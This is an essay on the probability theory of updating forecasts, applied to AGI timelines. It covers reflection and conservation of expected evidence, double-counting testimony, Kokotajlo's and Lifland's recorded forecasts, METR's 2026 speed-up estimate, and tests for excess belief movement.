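It doesn't commit her to every change she can foresee. *Radical Probabilism* considers a psychedelic pill that would rewrite a person's beliefs. She needn't adopt those beliefs in advance, because she trusts only the results of what she regards as a good way of thinking. (A bookmaker could still take money from someone who knew she was going to swallow the pill, but the remedy is to leave the pill alone.)

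### How far to move

If the forecaster stands by her estimates and thinks running the model is a good way to form an opinion, she should be at 47% today. Going to 50% would treat a 70% chance as a certainty. At 47%, she has a 70% chance of rising by three points and a 30% chance of falling by seven. She had expected the less likely output to leave her forecast unchanged, but she must now be willing to return to 40% if she gets it.

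She may instead decide that she had misjudged the other 30% of cases. A model that failed to support an early date might lower her credence sharply, perhaps to 16.7%. Her expected credence would then be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 16.7% = 40%, so her original 40% was right.

Moving to 50% could also be an overreaction to a model she only half trusts, in which case she should plan to react less. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) makes the general point that someone who violates reflection is incoherent and should fix that, but that the principle provides no method for doing so. She therefore has to work out which of her numbers she believes least.

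### Reactions to things already expected

The strongest case for updating early comes from Carlsmith's account of his own reactions. He had expected language models to improve fast, but when he tried the latest ones in 2023, some part of him was surprised anyway, and he became more worried. He also read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation, even though a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing something of the kind. He suspected that he was mostly reacting to information he had had for years and failed to use.

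Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with credences in an AI catastrophe. Someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". She would put the risk at 50% if she saw such a model, and at 10% if the model turned out not to be scary smart. Her credence today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the model is far off and hard to imagine, so she guesses that she would put the risk at only 20% after seeing it, which gives her 18% overall. This is 24 points too low, and she could discover the error now by properly imagining the encounter. Carlsmith thinks his own 5% estimate from 2021 had the same fault. He had given a 65% chance to the relevant kind of AI existing by 2070, so his estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if it did. When he pictured himself facing machines that outstripped humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened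 than an 8% risk would suggest.

A forecaster may be nearly sure that AI agents will soon complete a month's worth of programming unaided, and know that watching one do it would shorten her AGI timelines by years. If she would still endorse that reaction after calming down, she should shorten her timelines by most of that amount now.

It is hard for a forecaster to decide whether she should endorse a reaction she expects to have later. Carlsmith compares the problem to a fear of flying. A nervous passenger knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise it beforehand. Carlsmith trusts his later reactions to AI more than he would trust the passenger's fear, because he will have more data by then and because a word like "superintelligence" is hard to take in from a distance. He calls this a judgment call and insists on applying it in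 both directions, so if he expects to find advanced AI less frightening up close, he should worry less now.

Counting the same evidence several times can produce a trend as steady as underreacting does, but it moves a forecaster's credence too far. For example, a forecaster might start at 40% on AGI by 2035 and see a benchmark result that is one and a half times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. She correctly updates to 50%. Over the next few months, three colleagues announce shorter timelines. She treats each announcement as fresh evidence of the same strength and moves to 60%, 69% and then 77%.

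If all three colleagues were reacting to the same benchmark result and added no judgment of their own, she should go back to 50%. If they checked the result or understood it better than she did, the right figure is somewhat higher. Someone who saw only her published numbers might tell her to move straight to 90%, which would make the error worse. She may also foresee that she will count the result again each time a colleague mentions it, but like the nervous passenger's fear, that is not a reason to change her forecast now.

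A forecaster's record of credences looks much the same whether she has been slow to use her evidence or has counted it more than once. To tell the two apart, she has to write down what moved her each time and ask whether she would have expected it given the items already on the list. The list also helps with a problem that Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith. People may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates swing with whichever part they are thinking about.

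## What runs of shortening forecasts show, for one person and for many

A forecaster can record why she changed her forecast each time, but other people usually see only the dates she published and have to judge from those whether she has been slow to update. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked together on AI 2027, have an unusually full public record of their forecasts. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, going back to 2018, and it has published several updates since.

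### Two forecasters since 2018

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070* (human–machine parity) | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050* (human-level machine intelligence) | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 ("point of no return") | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (transformative AI) |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 in July (transformative AI) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
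| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029† | about mid-2033† |

Asterisks mark medians that the group guessed from Kokotajlo's stated probability for 2040 (30% in 2018 and 40% in 2020), because he had given no other figure. Daggers mark medians calculated from the January dates, using the AI Futures Project's report in April that both medians had moved earlier by about 1.5 years. Where the table names no milestone, the forecast was for AGI, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older statements used the term more loosely.

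Both men moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo said that an argument about the gap between benchmark scores and real work had persuaded him, and by November he thought events were running behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland corrected errors in the group's model and then built a new one, which gave later dates.

Fast progress can lengthen a forecast if the forecaster expected it to be even faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. But there had been reasonable arguments for expecting still faster progress, with large jumps, and the jumps hadn't come. Kokotajlo recommended Greenblatt's analysis and put his own median at the end of 2029.

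Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved seven years earlier between January 2024 and April 2025. Extending that trend would have put his median at about 2027 by January 2026, but it was 2035. Ten months later, he thought it likely that AI would replace human AI researchers during 2027. The extrapolation would have looked foolish in January and far-sighted in November, although the date of AGI was still unknown.

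The limits on rising credences give a rough test of the earlier moves. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave 30% to human–machine parity by 2040, so he could coherently give at most a 60% chance to that credence ever reaching 50%. By late 2020 his recorded median was 2030. In July 2022 Lifland gave about 20% to transformative AI by 2036, so he could coherently give at most about a 40% chance to his median ever falling to 2036 or earlier. By mid-2024 it was 2035. His 2021 forecast had given "more than a 10% chance" by 2036. If that meant only slightly more, the limit then was only slightly above 20%.

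Moves of that size should be fairly uncommon but far from impossible. The larger moves are harder to judge because the necessary numbers are missing. If Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance in 2018, he could give at most a 20% chance to his median ever reaching 2030, but the record doesn't include the chance he actually gave AGI by 2030.

The milestones also differ slightly, and the inequality applies to only one claim at a time. The Metaculus question behind the 2018 figure could resolve before AGI as the group now defines it, although Kokotajlo took the two to mean roughly the same thing. His 2030 date was for a point of no return, which might come before AGI. Lifland's 20% was for transformative AI, while his 2035 median was for AGI.

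We can't multiply 60% by 40% and conclude that the chance of both moves was at most 24%, because the two men saw much of the same evidence and influenced each other. Lifland attributes part of his mid-2024 move to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

In 2026 the group focused on a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it went from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April. By August, Lifland and colleagues put his median at November 2027. Lifland's own median went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030.

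Part of the summer's shift may come from a change in what was being forecast. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, though some of the forecasters hadn't been allowing for them.

### A surprise in November 2026

The November 2026 update was a response to figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts.

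Improbable evidence can change a credence a lot. A credence has at most a 1/x chance of growing x-fold, so evidence with a 4% chance of appearing can multiply it by up to 25, for example from 2% to 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to AGI arriving by some early date, and would raise that to 70% if she saw evidence E, which she considers 4% likely. For her expected credence to equal 20%, she needs to fall only to 17.9% if E doesn't appear. She then has a 96% chance of losing about two points and a 4% chance of gaining fifty. A large jump is therefore not a sign that she violated conservation of expected evidence, provided that she really did consider the evidence improbable.

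It still counts against the model that made the evidence improbable. Suppose she had been 80% confident in that model and 20% confident in a rival that gave E a 30% chance. Once E happens, her confidence in the first model should drop to 35%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their own model but reached no firm conclusion. They also ran the old model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

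The result is less surprising for two reasons. METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, so its estimate is noisy and can come out high when the real effect is smaller. The 4% also came from a model, and a forecaster who allows for errors in her model should have given the same result a somewhat higher chance.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought that many people who shortened their timelines that month were making up for earlier failures to update. He asked what they had expected to read in a METR report from inside Anthropic, given what the AI companies were already saying about their own pace. The complaint is fair for anyone who had expected roughly that report. Someone whose model gave the result less than a 4% chance may have reacted coherently, and her mistake, if she made one, was giving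 so little weight to the companies' statements beforehand. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now updating too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### How much a coherent forecast moves

Economists have a way to check a record of credences without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a person changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her credence p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For a coherent person, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

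To see why, take one step, from p to p′. Multiplying out the brackets shows that movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

Before the news arrives, 2p − 1 is a known number, and by conservation of expected evidence p − p′ averages zero. So the whole expression averages zero, at this step and at every later one. If the question eventually resolves, no uncertainty remains, so total movement should average the starting value of p(1 − p).

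The forecaster from earlier is at 40% and will go to 58% with probability 25% or to 34% with probability 75%. Her expected movement is 0.25 × 0.18² + 0.75 × 0.06² = 0.0108. Her uncertainty will fall by the same amount on average, from 0.24 to 0.2292.

Steady trends involve very little movement, because squaring makes small steps tiny. The earlier forecaster, who rises from 60% to 100% over five years as an obstacle fails to appear, has a total movement of about 0.035, while the average over all her possible futures is 0.24. She is still coherent, because the futures in which she finds the obstacle and drops to zero in one step have much more movement and raise the average.

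For this reason, Augenblick and Rabin show that a single record can give grounds for rejecting coherence if it moved too much, but not if it moved too little. From a starting credence of 50%, a coherent person has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, which would take 68 swings of 20 percentage points each. So one forecaster's history could be used to show that she revises her forecasts too much, but not that she revises them too little, which is what critics of AGI forecasters usually allege.

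A record of dates is even less useful for this test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if somebody reports only her expected value for a quantity, and not how uncertain she is about it, any sequence of reports could be very likely for some coherent person. A run of mean dates therefore can't be tested by itself. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates are medians, and a coherent person's median today doesn't even have to equal the average of the medians she might report later. Their dates therefore can't pass or fail this test.

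The test becomes useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, once the economists had removed rapid fluctuations. An algorithm's estimates of each team's chance of winning during baseball games moved about 7% too little.

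So the volunteers, on the whole, changed their forecasts too much. AGI forecasters could still be updating too slowly, since the test detects a tendency to drift towards or away from 50%, and Augenblick and Rabin note that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one particular answer. But the result is a reason not to assume that human forecasters are generally too slow to update.

### Coherent forecasters with bad expectations

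Even with unlimited data, a test of this kind checks both whether a forecaster updates coherently and whether her probabilities for what she will see are accurate. Coherent updating only guarantees that her future credences average to her current one under her own probabilities, which may be wrong. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example in which they are. Everyone starts at 50%, and later a quarter of them are at 80% and the rest are certain.

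They could all have updated perfectly. Suppose each of them had given a 31% chance to a signal that would move her to 80%, a 25% chance to one that would move her to 100%, and a 44% chance to one that would move her to zero. Weighted by their chances, these forecasts average about 50%. The third signal never comes, and her mistake was to think it might. Molavi proves that an observer who doesn't know what signals people expected can explain almost any pattern this way. The main exception is someone who comes to believe something she had given no chance.

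A forecaster who gives an obstacle a 40% chance and never finds one may be in the same position. A critic can say that 40% was too high, but the upward trend alone doesn't show that, so he needs an argument about AI.

### Weighing the evidence for sluggishness

A trend is still some evidence that a forecaster updates too slowly, because slow updaters produce trends more often. Someone who replied to Lewis guessed that slow updaters are about twice as likely as coherent forecasters to show a predictable trend like those on Metaculus, but admitted making the figure up. If that figure were right, a reader who starts with even odds that a forecaster is a slow updater should be about 67% confident of it after seeing such a trend.

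If ten forecasters had independent trends, each trend would multiply the odds by 2, bringing them to about 1,000 to 1. But AGI forecasters aren't independent, because they are all watching the same history of AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, and anyone who had expected the older, slower pace would have had to revise in the same direction. If that shared surprise explains all ten trends, together they multiply the odds by little more than 2.

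Todd provides the best evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, and also shows why that evidence is hard to interpret. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters had expected slower progress than he did. Company leaders were the main exception, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

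Todd traces his misses largely to one uncertainty. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay at the faster rate or fall back, so he often forecast something halfway. That was a sensible response to real doubt, but when the faster trend continued, many of his forecasts were too slow at once. His other mistake was in his reasoning, and he could have corrected it without any new evidence. On the kind of curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%.

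Neither mistake is quite the same as sluggish updating. A forecast can be too slow because the forecaster started from a bad estimate, even if she responds correctly to everything afterwards. Detecting sluggishness requires Nordhaus's check of whether her past revisions predict her next one. The study of Metaculus that took up Scott Alexander's puzzle ran this check on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On average, a fall was slightly more likely the day after a rise, probably because the forecasts were noisy. The questions with the most forecasters may have shown a little momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next.

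That is reassuring about ordinary forecasting questions over days or weeks, but less so about AGI, where the complaint is that people take years to absorb what they know. A forecaster could show no daily momentum and still revise too little every year. The evidence makes it plausible that many AGI forecasters reacted too slowly, but most of that evidence comes from their errors about AI rather than from the direction of their revisions.

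### Watching someone else come round

A person can also expect a trend in someone else's credence when neither of them is making a mistake. Suppose Anne puts the probability of AGI by 2035 at 80% and Bob puts it at 20%. They agree that a forthcoming experiment has a 70% chance of indicating the correct answer, whichever answer that is. If the result indicates AGI by 2035, Bob will move up to 36.8%. Otherwise he will move down to 9.7%.

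Bob's forecast will rise to 36.8% if the evidence points to AGI and fall to 9.7% if it doesn't. He thinks there is a 38% chance that it will, so he expects his forecast to average 20%, the same as now. Anne thinks there is a 62% chance, so she expects his forecast to average 0.62 × 36.8% + 0.38 × 9.7% = 26.5%. Bob expects her forecast to fall from 80% to an average of 73.5%.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove this in general for two people who disagree about a yes-or-no claim but agree about how reliable the evidence is. Each expects the evidence to move the other's view towards their own, though not past it, and to move it further when the evidence is better. If the experiment were right 90% of the time, Anne would expect Bob's probability to average 51.9%. The theorem assumes that neither treats the other's opinion as evidence.

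If Anne is right about AGI, Bob will probably drift towards her view over a series of such experiments, much as Yudkowsky complained that others did. Anne may well have been wiser than Bob to begin with, but the drift doesn't show that he handles evidence badly.

People seem to have some grasp of this. In an experiment reported in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) asked participants to predict how new information would change another person's beliefs. When both started with the same credence, participants predicted no drift in either direction. When their credences differed, participants expected the other person to move towards them. But they expected better information to make little extra difference, while the theorem implies it should make a lot.

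The same problem affects averages over a crowd. Anne's and Bob's credences average 50% today. Anne expects that average to be 53.3% after the first experiment, while Bob expects 46.7%. Each can therefore predict a trend in the crowd's average, upward for Anne and downward for Bob, while expecting none in their own credence.

A crowd's average can also move even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters give 20% to AGI by 2035 and five give 60%, for an average of 40%. Over the next year, three of those at 20% drop out and three newcomers join at 60%. The average rises 12 points to 52%, although the seven people who answered both times gave the same answers.
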